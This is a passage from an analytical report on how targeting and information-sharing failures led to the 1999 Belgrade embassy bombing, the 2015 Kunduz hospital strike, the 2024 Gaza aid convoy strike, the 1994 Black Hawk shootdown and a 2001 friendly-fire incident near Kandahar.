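The no-strike check compared the target's coordinates with the recorded locations of protected sites. The databases still placed the Chinese embassy in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, so the check found no embassy near the target. Tenet said that the correct address would have exposed the mistake, which is hard to dispute, because the embassy would have appeared at the target's coordinates.

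In effect, the check protected a building the embassy had left three years earlier. One official at the May briefing recalled looking through that night's targets after hearing the news and thinking first of the Ministry of Defence in Old Belgrade, the target closest to the embassy's recorded address.

Other checks had the same weakness. The State Department admitted that the target database and the "no-hit list" were not built independently, so both contained the old address. Reviewers at US European Command, which oversaw American forces in the region, compared the coordinates in the target file with those a government mapping analyst had entered in a database. A match could not confirm that the building was the right one.

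The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book, and American officials had visited the new building. On 10 May, intelligence officials said they had searched their messages and found no report of the move. By June, investigators had found a 1997 report with the correct address, which nobody had entered in the database.

Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets, and embassies were not targets. American embassies received more attention because someone might have to evacuate them. He also described database work as unrewarding and often the first thing cut when money was short. This explains the error better than the "old map" of the early news reports, which Tenet thought had received too much attention. A new map would have helped in Belgrade in 1999, but it would soon have been out of date too.

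A week after the bombing, Tenet wrote in a message to staff, which the CIA (1999) released ten years later, that the databases of the DIA, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) and European Command all lacked the embassy's correct location. MIDB was probably one of these, since it is a DIA database that already existed in 1999, but Tenet's message, the two main accounts and Hamre's testimony do not name it.

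### The officer who called Naples

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one. Checking targets was not part of the officer's job, but the officer had heard about this one by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the marked spot. According to the New York Times, the officer raised the matter with an official at NIMA eight days before the attack. The official tried to arrange a meeting with the analyst who had proposed the target, but it never took place. A few days later NIMA supplied six more images, which convinced the officer that the building was not the directorate.

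On Tuesday 4 May the officer phoned the military task force in Naples and explained the discrepancy. That evening the officer found more evidence of it, but left for a training course on 6 May without reporting this evidence. The officer did not yet know that the directorate was on the list for attack.

The officer returned on Friday afternoon to find that the attack was due that night. The officer could not reach the contact in Naples, and by the time another officer there took the call, the bomber was on its way. Accounts of the call differ. Staff in Europe told investigators they had understood that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate, which would have made it a legitimate target. Officers in Naples told the New York Times that the caller hadn't made the problem sound serious enough to take the target off the list.

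The doubt was about the supply agency, and nobody suspected an embassy. It should still have been enough to delay the attack, because an office building wasn't going to move. Tenet acknowledged that the question never reached senior managers who might have been able to stop the attack. CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) shows that in October 1999 the agency's accountability board was still asking why an employee who had discussed the possible mistake on the day of the bombing had not told a supervisor.

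The CIA dismissed one employee in April 2000 and punished six others, including a senior official and four managers. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reported that the other punishments ranged from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, and that Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm. China's foreign ministry said the Americans had told it of eight sanctions, and the published accounts don't explain the difference.

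Some of those punished thought the blame had fallen on people who were too junior. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports that one sued, arguing that the mistake would not have happened if a superior had consulted people who knew Belgrade. Tenet's earlier testimony to Congress partly supports this complaint. He said that people who knew the embassy's location should have been consulted, and that senior managers had given the targeting work little guidance.

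### China's objections and the claim of a deliberate attack

China rejected the explanation. The Independent reported that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering's account. Responding to the punishments, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) objected that the embassy had "unmistakable symbols". This is a fair criticism of reviewers who relied on overhead images, but it does not show that they recognised the building.

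According to *Discourses of Sociotechnical Error* (2025), Chinese media also argued that American intelligence and weapons were too accurate for such a mistake. But the bombs would have hit the embassy just as precisely whether it was targeted deliberately or by mistake, so their accuracy isn't evidence of intent.

The more specific allegation came in October 1999, when the Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen reported that NATO had attacked the embassy on purpose after discovering that it was retransmitting Yugoslav army radio signals. Their sources were several unnamed NATO officers, most of them European, who said they would lose their jobs if they spoke openly. According to Wikipedia, one reported claim was that a NATO map of places not to hit showed the embassy in the right location. If so, the official account would be wrong on a central point. The New York Times, however,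 found the old address on the American and British lists.

Other evidence was circumstantial. In *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999), American officials and a Western diplomat said that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the dead were intelligence officers. FAIR, a media watchdog that had pressed American newspapers to investigate, noted that the CIA office that proposed the target belonged to the agency's covert operations branch. NATO never bombed the real directorate afterwards, despite its supposed importance. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* describes another theory, about an American stealth aircraft that Yugoslav forces had shot down weeks earlier.

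On the other side, the New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence of intent, although its foreign editor called the CIA's story "bizarre". The CIA's internal papers from 1999 also describe the bombing as a misidentification. They deserve some weight because they were not written for the public, but they cannot rule out a plan that a few people kept secret.

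The bombing was more likely an accident. The official account identifies a specific faulty method and shows how it led to the wrong building, while the public case for a deliberate attack depends heavily on unnamed sources whose evidence outsiders cannot check. The CIA's lack of experience with targeting also makes the strange sequence of errors easier to believe.

### What changed afterwards

Some fixes came quickly. American officials phoned foreign missions in Washington to ask for the addresses of their countries' embassies in Belgrade, Waller reported in Time. By the time Pickering spoke in Beijing, the government had published new city maps and updated its records of diplomatic buildings. Tenet told Congress that the DIA and NIMA had set up procedures for making critical updates quickly, and that government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Hamre suggested that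 target files should state how the target was located, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries.

The system for keeping databases current was harder to change. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had called for accurate, up-to-date databases in a secret strategy paper two months before the bombing. A year after that strategy paper, a senior military intelligence official told Hess that the agencies were working together slightly better but had a long way to go.

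The handling of coordinates did improve. A guess based on house numbers should not pass the Joint Chiefs' 2016 rules for measuring aimpoints, although it isn't clear how much those rules were a response to Belgrade.

The records themselves improved much less. MIDB still depended on manual updates two decades later, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform after Minab. The promise to report embassy moves was useful, but it relied on American officials noticing a move and passing it on, and it did not cover schools.

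## Kunduz, 2015, and the Gaza aid convoy, 2024: protective data that did not reach the crew

The no-strike list had the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address. In Kunduz and Gaza, the militaries held correct information about the people they attacked, but it had not reached those who were choosing the target. An American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, although the no-strike list had the hospital at the right address. In Gaza in 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people from an aid convoy after the Israeli military had approved the convoy's journey.

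### A hospital that dozens of officers knew about

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) opened a trauma centre in Kunduz in August 2011. The centre treated about 350 patients a month, including wounded fighters from both sides of the war, and unarmed guards kept weapons out. Much of what outsiders know about the American side of the attack comes from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which the military finished in November 2015 and published the following April with many passages redacted. The investigators found that the trauma centre had been on the no-strike list since 28 October 2014.

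The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day MSF sent the coalition's headquarters the names and coordinates of its four sites there, and a United Nations aid official emailed much the same details. Officers passed the trauma centre's coordinates on to at least 35 people. However, MSF's other three sites did not appear on the no-strike list, the database that planners are supposed to check, until 23 October, almost three weeks after the attack.

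American special forces and Afghan troops fought their way into Kunduz on the night of 30 September. Staff officers and lawyers had approved the plans for the operation without consulting the no-strike list, because the approval process did not require it. The Americans began with a single 1:50,000 map. At that scale, the hospital and the building they later meant to attack are about eight millimetres apart.

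They set up a base in the police chief's compound and expected to stay for a day. On the evening of 2 October they were still there, short of sleep and under repeated attack. An Afghan unit planned to seize an Afghan intelligence service building about 500 metres away. The American commander, who believed the Taliban controlled the building, agreed to provide air support.

### Taking off without the list

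The aircraft was an AC-130U gunship, which circles above a target and fires guns from its side. The plane already supporting the troops had run out of ammunition, so commanders sent the gunship 69 minutes early. Its crew missed the usual briefing and left with little more than the ground force's position, call sign and radio frequency. They had no charts of protected sites, and nobody had loaded no-strike data for Kunduz into the guidance systems. Air force doctrine set no minimum for the maps and documents a gunship crew must carry, so leaving without them broke no rule.

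At 6:47 p.m. an officer at the air headquarters emailed the crew updated files, including one that marked the hospital. The crew never saw the email. The aircraft's data link failed at 9:09 p.m., which cut off its email. Investigators later examined the computer and found from the time stamp that the message had arrived at 3:26 p.m. on 4 October, the day after the attack.

The failed link only partly explains why the file did not reach the crew. Headquarters had emailed it before the gunship took off and more than two hours before the link went down, so something else had already delayed it. The radios still worked, but nobody at headquarters asked whether the file had arrived, read the coordinates aloud or relayed them through another aircraft.

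According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew "did not have ready access" to the no-strike database. The investigators were harsher, finding that the crew knew they had missed the briefing and should have called headquarters to ask for the list.

### From an open field to a T-shaped building

At about 1 a.m. the American controller directing aircraft from the ground radioed accurate coordinates for the intelligence building. But the gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and from that distance its camera pointed at an open field about 330 metres from the building.

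The crew looked for something more plausible and found a large compound about 300 metres from the field, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see the hospital or the intelligence building. They were relying on what the Afghans told them, and they did not tell the crew this. The navigator did not read out the coordinates of the compound on the screen, so the people on the ground could not tell which compound they had confirmed.

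The navigator then reported nine men in the compound. The controller replied that the Taliban held it and that the men were therefore hostile, a judgment that violated coalition guidance. The crew had seen people walking around and sitting in chairs, but nobody with a weapon.

The best chance to correct the mistake came when the gunship moved directly over Kunduz. The operator of its television camera entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera settled on the intelligence building. The operator told the crew that the building looked like a prison and asked to be completely sure of the compound before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to an open field, and asked for a description of the target instead.

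The description specified a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which investigators noted fits typical urban areas in Afghanistan. The crew asked which side the gate was on, and the controller said the north. The hospital had a gate with a covered overhang on its north side, while the only vehicle gate at the real target, the intelligence building, was on the south. The most specific detail in the description therefore roughly matched the hospital instead of the target.

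The crew later asked the controller to confirm that the building to strike was the T-shaped one, and the controller did. Investigators criticised the navigator for leading communication, and this exchange is an example, because the crew supplied the detail and the controller, who could not see the building, only had to agree.

A description helps confirm a target only if it rules out the other buildings nearby. Coordinates do that far better, and the crew had the right ones. But the crew seems to have stopped trusting the coordinates after the first reading pointed to a field, even though the second was correct.

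The ground commander ordered the attack believing that the Afghan unit's convoy was under fire near the intelligence building. The convoy was actually about 9 kilometres away and not under fire, and the gunship's crew had been tracking it. The crew began the attack at 2:08 a.m.

### Who had the list and who had the aim

Checking a target against the no-strike list requires both the list and the location where the weapon is aimed. Until 2:07 a.m., only the crew knew which compound they were watching, while only people on the ground had the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had also given the ground commander the locations of MSF's sites by voice. The commander did not take this information to the police compound, but acknowledged that they may have received the hospital's coordinates again during the fighting. Even with the list, the commander could not have checked the target, because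 the crew had not reported where they were aiming.

At 2:07 a.m. a crew member radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where the staff could have compared them with the list. The crew member used the wrong radio procedure, and the officer at the other end did not acknowledge the message or plot the location. The gunship fired at 2:08 a.m.

A minute is hardly enough time to check coordinates, but the crew had no need to hurry. They had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and had recently refuelled, and the investigators concluded that the target was not urgent. If the rules had required the crew to wait for a reply, someone would probably have had to look up the coordinates.

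### Thirty minutes of gunfire

At 2:19 a.m. MSF's country representative phoned an officer at the special operations headquarters in Bagram and said that an airstrike was hitting the trauma centre. The officer told the operations centre, where staff believed that the trauma centre lay south of what the gunship was shooting at. They radioed the crew and asked them to confirm that the trauma centre was undamaged. The crew answered that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building, which neither they nor the staff knew was the trauma centre.

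Headquarters understood that the gunship was hitting the hospital at 2:25 a.m., according to the investigators' findings, but their narrative puts this at 2:33, when an officer returned to the operations centre and announced, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." Headquarters then called the ground commander, who told the controller, who at 2:38 told the crew to stop. The operations centre had spoken to the gunship directly a few minutes earlier and could have ordered a ceasefire then while it worked out what was happening.

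The crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. MSF counted 105 patients in the hospital when the attack began and said the attack lasted about an hour. The investigators found that at least 30 people died and 37 were wounded. According to MSF, the death toll later rose to 42, including 14 of its staff.

### Could the Americans investigate themselves?

The military disciplined people but prosecuted nobody. US Central Command lists 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for action. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. General John Campbell, the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, accepted that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. He did not call these failures a war crime, and Central Command explained that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The UN mission in Afghanistan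 had written that the strike "may amount to a war crime".

On 7 October 2015, days after the strike, MSF called for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that examines alleged violations of the laws of war. The commission made itself available, but neither the American nor the Afghan government had consented by 5 November, when MSF (2015) published its internal review.

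That review draws on 60 debriefings of hospital staff, along with photographs, emails and phone records. Christopher Stokes, the charity's general director, said the attack looked deliberate to the people inside the hospital, with "a purpose to kill and destroy". He added that MSF did not know why, since it could not see what the crew saw from the cockpit and did not know what had happened in the chain of command.

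The cockpit transcript, published six months later, makes a deliberate attack on a hospital unlikely. The crew argued about what they were looking at and never mentioned a hospital. American intelligence believed that insurgents were inside the trauma centre, which had treated many wounded Taliban fighters, but the investigators found that the crew knew nothing about this.

MSF still had good reason to want outsiders in charge of the investigation. Campbell appointed the investigators, who came from outside Afghanistan, and decided which of their findings to approve. Campbell rejected several general findings as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike and replaced the investigators' recommendations, keeping some of their ideas. But Campbell's headquarters ran the approval process that had left out the no-strike list. A few days before the attack, Campbell had also pressed an Afghan leader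 on a video call about efforts to retake the city, and an American officer on the call came away believing that failure was not an option. The published report is unusually detailed and often damning, but commanders should not be able to reject findings about systems they run.

### How an aid group tells an army where it is going

A hospital stays in one place, so one entry on a list can protect it for years, but a convoy needs a new entry for every journey. Aid groups therefore send a *movement notification*, which gives the route, time and vehicle details that should keep a military from attacking the convoy. Aid workers and soldiers often call the whole arrangement deconfliction.

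In Gaza these notifications go to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), which belongs to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's defence force, described the procedure in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), after the government asked him for advice on Israel's response to the attack.

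World Central Kitchen, an American charity that feeds people in disasters and wars, filled in an agreed template for each trip. The template listed the task, the specific vehicles, the planned route and the names of the staff, with photographs. The liaison office translated the details and sent the approved version to Southern Command, the Israeli headquarters responsible for Gaza. Southern Command then had to pass it down to the divisions, brigades and drone operators.

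By Binskin's account, World Central Kitchen did this well, and the liaison office considered it a model for other aid groups. On 1 April 2024 the charity was due to collect a food shipment that had arrived by sea. The operation was so well known that a senior Israeli commander was at the jetty during the day.

### The annex that did not reach the brigade

The Israeli military's operations order for the delivery dealt mainly with the jetty. The details of the convoy's journey were in a separate annex, which went out within Southern Command several hours later. The brigade whose staff directed the drones that night did not know those details. The charity's notification had reached Southern Command through the liaison office, but it did not reach the brigade.

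Israeli investigators said that higher levels of Southern Command had not passed the information down. Binskin was less sure, and wrote of a failure to "fully disseminate and/or fully read" the order and the annex. Checking the distribution list would help if nobody sent the annex to the brigade, but not if it arrived and nobody opened it.

The eight trucks and their escort finished loading by about 8:30 p.m. and waited for permission to move. On the way to the warehouse, a local guard on top of one truck fired a gun into the air. The brigade officer in charge of air and artillery support saw this on the drone video and concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy.

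The guards should not have been armed. World Central Kitchen had hired them through a local contractor, and its approved plan did not mention guns. The liaison office told Binskin that it would have refused a request for armed guards. Binskin could not establish how the armed men came to be there, or rule out that the contractor had links to Hamas. The notification was therefore incomplete, and a brigade officer who had read all of it would still have had reason to worry about an armed man.

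The brigade's staff did ask the liaison office about the guns. The office, which had the complete plan, including the vehicles, tried to reach the convoy, then the charity's other staff, and finally the charity's headquarters in the United States. After several attempts, headquarters reached a colleague on WhatsApp who had gone ahead to the warehouse and who said the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the first missile hit. Binskin does not mention anybody telling the brigade during this time that the white pickups on its screens belonged to World Central Kitchen.

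At the warehouse the trucks went inside, and the charity's vehicles parked outside next to the guards' car. Brigade staff asked for permission to attack the vehicles, and their superiors refused because the aid convoy was too close. The division commander also ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The brigade therefore knew this was an aid delivery, but its staff apparently did not know that the charity's pickups were part of it. According to Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza*, the fire control centre had not noticed them join the convoy.

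When the vehicles left, the guards drove north and the aid workers drove west. One drone followed the guards to another warehouse, where up to four gunmen got out and went inside before anyone could attack them. Another drone stayed with the three aid vehicles. A drone operator thought one of the aid workers had put a gun into a vehicle. Military officials said in a briefing reported by Michigan Public that it appears to have been only a bag.

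Brigade staff decided that the division commander's order no longer applied, because the vehicles had left the trucks behind. Between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m. they had the drones strike all three vehicles, about two minutes apart. Survivors from the first vehicle ran to the second, and survivors from the second ran to the third. Binskin thought one person had probably died in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third.

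How much of this the missing annex explains is open to argument. It probably explains why the brigade mistook the pickups for Hamas vehicles, and Binskin thought that people who knew the plan saw the same events "through a different lens". With the annex, the brigade would probably not have fired at all. But staff also needed the division commander's approval to strike in that area. Even without the annex, the brigade's own rules should have stopped it after the first missile, because staff were supposed to identify each vehicle afresh before firing on it. They did not do this for the second and third vehicles, and Binskin assessed that six of the seven deaths followed from that violation.

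### Why the roof markings did not help

World Central Kitchen had put its logo on the roofs of its vehicles so that aircraft could recognise them. The Israeli military said the drone cameras could not make out the logos because it was dark. Military aircraft commonly use infrared cameras at night, which detect differences in heat rather than reflected light. A thin sticker soon reaches nearly the same temperature as the roof under it, so the logo can be hard to see even when the vehicle shows up clearly.

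The charity knew that travelling at night was risky and preferred to avoid it. Trips to and from the jetty needed real-time approval from the military, which was meant to protect the convoy, but delays in getting it had already pushed earlier deliveries into the dark. On 1 April, a delay again pushed the convoy into the dark, which helped make its other protection useless.

In Kunduz, MSF staff had laid two of the charity's flags on the hospital roof the afternoon before the attack. The American investigators thought a red cross or red crescent might have prevented the strike. Perhaps it would have, since a crew may not recognise a charity's flag, but an unlit red cross would have been hard to see in the dark, as the stickers in Gaza were. The investigators also noted that the hospital was brightly lit, which should have seemed odd to the crew for a Taliban command post with military aircraft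 overhead.

### Three days of investigation and two years of waiting

The Israeli military opened its inquiry the day after the strike and completed it in less than 72 hours. A fact-finding body led by Yoav Har-Even, a reserve major general, conducted the inquiry (IDF, 2024). The chief of the general staff then dismissed the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, and the major who had guided the strikes, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command.

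World Central Kitchen demanded an independent commission. SBS's *Two officers dismissed as Israel admits 'grave mistake' in aid worker killings* quotes its warning that without systemic change there would be "more military failures, more apologies and more grieving families".

Binskin judged the Israeli inquiry more favorably. He thought the fact-finding body, which is outside the normal chain of command, had found most of the main problems at a speed that Western militaries would have struggled to beat. But its investigators had not spoken to World Central Kitchen or to the security company that employed three of the dead. The military's public statement said that officers had broken the rules, but not that Southern Command had failed to pass the convoy details it held to the brigade, or that the roof markings were invisible. Those two facts became public only in later interviews.

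Binskin's report was not the independent investigation that the charity wanted either. Binskin had no power to compel anyone to answer, and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. The sound might have shown what the operators knew about the convoy and whether anyone had doubts. The public has no record for Gaza comparable to the Kunduz transcript, which shows exactly where the camera operator's warning got lost.

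British media reported that the senior brigade officer involved had signed a letter in January 2024 calling for limits on aid to Gaza, which raised a question about motive. Binskin concluded that the military had not knowingly attacked the charity and left the letter for Israel's top military lawyer to consider.

That lawyer was expected to decide on criminal charges within a month or two of receiving the completed inquiry. The decision came in August 2026, more than two years after the strike. The National (2026) reported that the military now called the strike justified and would bring no charges, although at the time it had described the killings as a mistake and a failure. Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful" in a joint statement, and Poland also condemned it.

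### Would the changes have prevented either attack?

In Kunduz, the information reached the headquarters directly above the crew but was lost between the officer who emailed it and the aircraft. In Gaza, it stopped higher up, among staff who had working communications and hours to pass it on. Nobody had to confirm receipt in either case. The officer in Kunduz did not wait for the crew to answer, and Southern Command apparently had no system that would have revealed that the brigade was missing the annex. In both cases official channels had the information and failed to deliver it, whereas the analyst's note about the school in Minab never got into the official database.

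The American military began making fixes quickly. By 28 October 2015, two headquarters in Afghanistan had added the no-strike list to their process for approving operations. Campbell's recommendations also called for a standard procedure for using the list, a review after every strike on a building, and backup communications in case the main system failed during an operation.

The backup plan addresses the Kunduz failure most directly, because it would have given headquarters a set procedure for reaching a crew without email. Adding the list to the approval process would have helped less directly, since no written plan covered the Afghan raid on the night of 2 October and a reviewer would have had nothing to check. Even so, that change might have given the ground commander a map of protected sites several days earlier. None of these measures would necessarily make a crew report where they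 are aiming early enough for someone to compare it with the list, and it is hard to tell from the public record how well the measures worked.

After the Gaza strike, the Israeli military changed the rules for approving strikes and had senior officers brief units before deployment on following procedures. It also set up a joint cell in which the liaison office and Southern Command meet aid groups daily and weekly. World Central Kitchen resumed its work on 29 April 2024 without confirmation that anything had changed, because it considered the risk of starvation greater than the risk to its staff. The security company found that coordination with the liaison office had improved, but in August 2024 Binskin wrote that the improvements were "yet to be tested". On the day Binskin's report came out, the Australian Foreign Minister called Gaza the deadliest place on earth to be an aid worker and was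 still pressing Israel for reform.

Regular meetings can make it more likely that a plan reaches the right brigade. They would not have let the staff watching a screen on 1 April identify the pickups in the perhaps ten minutes they had. For such situations, Binskin recommended reliable live communication between aid groups and the liaison office, markings that work at night, and sharing vehicles' GPS positions with the military. Live positions would also have shown the route changes missing from the written plan. But the aid group would have to trust the army with the exact location of every vehicle just after the army had killed the group's staff, and the positions would still have to reach the drone operator.

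## Equipment, flight-schedule and supply data: three cases from 1994 to 2008

In Kunduz and Gaza, the information that failed to arrive was meant to protect the people who died. Most military data has a more routine purpose. Flight schedules keep aircraft apart, satellite-navigation receivers show soldiers their position, and stock records help warehouses send the right parts. Mistakes with flight schedules and navigation receivers have killed dozens of people, and a mistake with stock records sent parts of American nuclear missiles to Taiwan.

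### Two helicopters and the wrong code

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks it as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. The passengers included American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. According to safety researcher Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the American commander at Zakhu, near the Turkish border, was about to leave and wanted two Kurdish leaders to meet the next commander.

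The helicopters and the fighters belonged to the same coalition operation, Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. The crew of one AWACS radar plane, flying over Turkey, was responsible for tracking and directing both.

Military aircraft recognise each other with a system called identification friend or foe. A fighter transmits a radio signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft automatically replies with a code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigations, describes four kinds of code, or modes. Mode I is a general signal with 32 possible codes. Mode II has 4,096 codes and identifies a particular aircraft. Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use, played no part in the no-fly zone. Mode IV is encrypted and is the most reliable, but both aircraft must have compatible codes loaded.

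A correct transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be faulty or set to the wrong code, or a mountain may be blocking the signal.

Aircraft were supposed to use Mode I code 42 over Turkey and 52 in the no-fly zone that day. The F-15 pilots changed to 52 as they entered the zone. The Black Hawk pilots, who had entered about an hour earlier, stayed on 42. This was apparently normal, as other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the Turkey code inside the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

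### A timetable with no times

The F-15 pilots also did not know that the helicopters were there. Each day the operation's staff issued an Air Tasking Order, which listed the aircraft flying, their times and their codes. For the Black Hawks it gave "as required" instead of times, because their schedules changed often.

More precise information existed, but it was not passed on reliably between the Army and the Air Force. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes weekly helicopter schedules that were too vague for planning and daily updates that arrived too late for the next day's order. There was no procedure for sending those updates from the Army's headquarters to the Air Force planners. The helicopter unit had not sent anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months, and a reorganisation had abolished the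 job of coordinating the two sides without replacing it.

Pilots of another fighter, the F-16, did have the helicopters' schedule. They sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter, so their squadron leader had made a special effort to get it. The F-15s normally flew higher, and their squadron leader had not done the same.

This made the gap harder for the operation's commander to see. The commander flew F-16s and saw the helicopter flights listed at F-16 briefings, so it was natural to assume that every squadron had the list. But the F-16 pilots were the only group of fighter pilots that had arranged to get their own copy.

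The blank schedule was more dangerous because nobody had told the fighter pilots about an exception to the written rules. Fighters had to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other coalition aircraft entered, but the helicopters were officially exempt because they flew to Zakhu so often. An F-15 pilot who knew the rule and saw no helicopter times on the schedule would reasonably expect an empty sky and treat anything already flying there as a likely intruder.

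### What the radar plane knew

The AWACS crew should have supplied the missing information, since they normally heard about helicopter flights by radio and could pass on what they heard. The Black Hawk pilots reported leaving Zakhu and gave their destination as "Lima", a code word for a place deep in the zone. The controller who took the call did not know the word, did not look it up, and still believed that the helicopters would stay near the border.

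When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their signals faded and the letter H that marked them disappeared from the radar display. The officer in charge of the controllers later said at a court-martial that the crew had thought the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground could see the same display, and the crew did not want to send them a marker that might be in the wrong place. That was a reasonable motive for deleting the marker, but it meant that nobody looking at the display could tell whether there were no helicopters in the area or whether some had been seen there ten minutes earlier. Keeping the marker and showing the time of the last signal beside it would have been more accurate than showing either a false position or nothing.

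The lead F-15 pilot found a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar and got no reply when he tried Mode I. An AWACS controller said there was nothing on the radar at that spot. On Mode IV, the pilot saw the friendly symbol for about a second, then nothing for four or five seconds. He later attributed the brief friendly reply to an equipment "anomaly". After the pilot's second report, the AWACS did have a radar return there, but the controller did not say it might be friendly.

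GAO reports that the AWACS began picking up replies identifying the helicopters as friendly about seven minutes before the shootdown, and that the replies were continuous for two of those minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The Air Force board found no evidence that the officers with access to this information had noticed or acted on it.

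The last check was visual identification. Each pilot made one pass, and the lead pilot told GAO that the look lasted three or four seconds. He mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The wingman saw two helicopters but did not identify them and did not say so clearly, and each pilot then fired one missile.

Training material had prepared the pilots poorly for this. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like armed Hinds. Leveson and colleagues found that none of the training photographs of Black Hawks showed the tanks. The Army had supplied helicopter pictures taken from the ground, but a fighter pilot would see a helicopter from above. The Black Hawks had several American flags painted on them, including one on the belly, but the pilots probably passed too fast and too far away to see any markings.

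### How much did the code matter?

The Air Force board blamed a chain of failures that began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters and ended with the pilots' misidentification. Its president, Major General James Andrus, concluded that the F-15s had received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong Mode I code. He could not explain why Mode IV failed, but his opinion, which GAO reprinted, lists several possible causes, including the wrong setting in the fighters, the two helicopters' replies interfering with each other, and the mountains.

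GAO thought Andrus was wrong about Mode I. An Air Force task force had examined the settings the pilots testified they had used, and concluded that the fighters should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply on some of their attempts, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time. The helicopters' Mode II codes were also correct. The written rules named Modes II and IV as the main way to identify friendly aircraft in the zone, but the lead pilot had told the wingman before take-off that they would use Modes I and IV.

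Accounts of the accident often confuse these details. For instance, the paper by Leveson and colleagues describes the task force's finding as about Mode IV, while *Engineering a Safer World* correctly describes it as about Modes I and II. Nobody has established why the fighters showed no reply. The lead pilot's account on the day differed from the one he gave nine days later, which made it hard to count the attempts.

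The missing schedule probably did more harm than the wrong code. If the order had listed two friendly helicopters between Zakhu and Irbil that morning, the pilots would have had to explain the failed electronic check. Without that listing, the lack of a reply seemed to confirm what they already expected.

The pilots also bore some of the blame. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack, but they did not. That requirement had come up about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that there was no need to hurry. The operation's commander suspected that the pilots wanted to make a kill before two F-16s, 10 to 15 minutes behind them, arrived. GAO thought it hard to say whether a call to the senior officer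 would have changed the outcome.

The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried and acquitted one of them, the officer in charge of the AWACS controllers. Most of the others received letters of reprimand or milder criticism. The Air Force later barred both pilots from flying duties for three years.

Commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours, which suggests that they had never been very hard to get. Every aircraft now had to pass a Mode IV check, confirmed by voice, before entering the zone. This was sensible because it tested the code while a wrong response was still harmless. The Black Hawks also got radios that could reach the fighters. Before the accident, the helicopters and F-15s could not have talked easily even on the same frequency, because the F-15s used newer anti-jamming equipment.

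### A battery change near Kandahar

In northern Iraq, people took a lack of information as evidence of an enemy. On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, a device gave information that looked complete but was for the wrong place.

American special forces were fighting the Taliban alongside Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that same day. An Air Force controller on the ground was using a satellite-navigation receiver to calculate target coordinates for aircraft. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), in the Washington Post, reported that the controller had just directed a Navy jet using coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds. A B-52 bomber crew needed them in decimal degrees, so the controller did the calculation again.

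Both formats describe the same point. There are 60 minutes in a degree, so 31 degrees 30 minutes is 31.5 degrees. The conversion is easy, but the controller had to produce a second set of numbers during a battle, and the battery died just afterwards.

When the controller replaced the battery in his GPS receiver, it came back on showing its own position. He did not know it would do this, and he read those coordinates to the bomber's crew. A 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb then hit the position he had given, where the Americans and their Afghan allies were.

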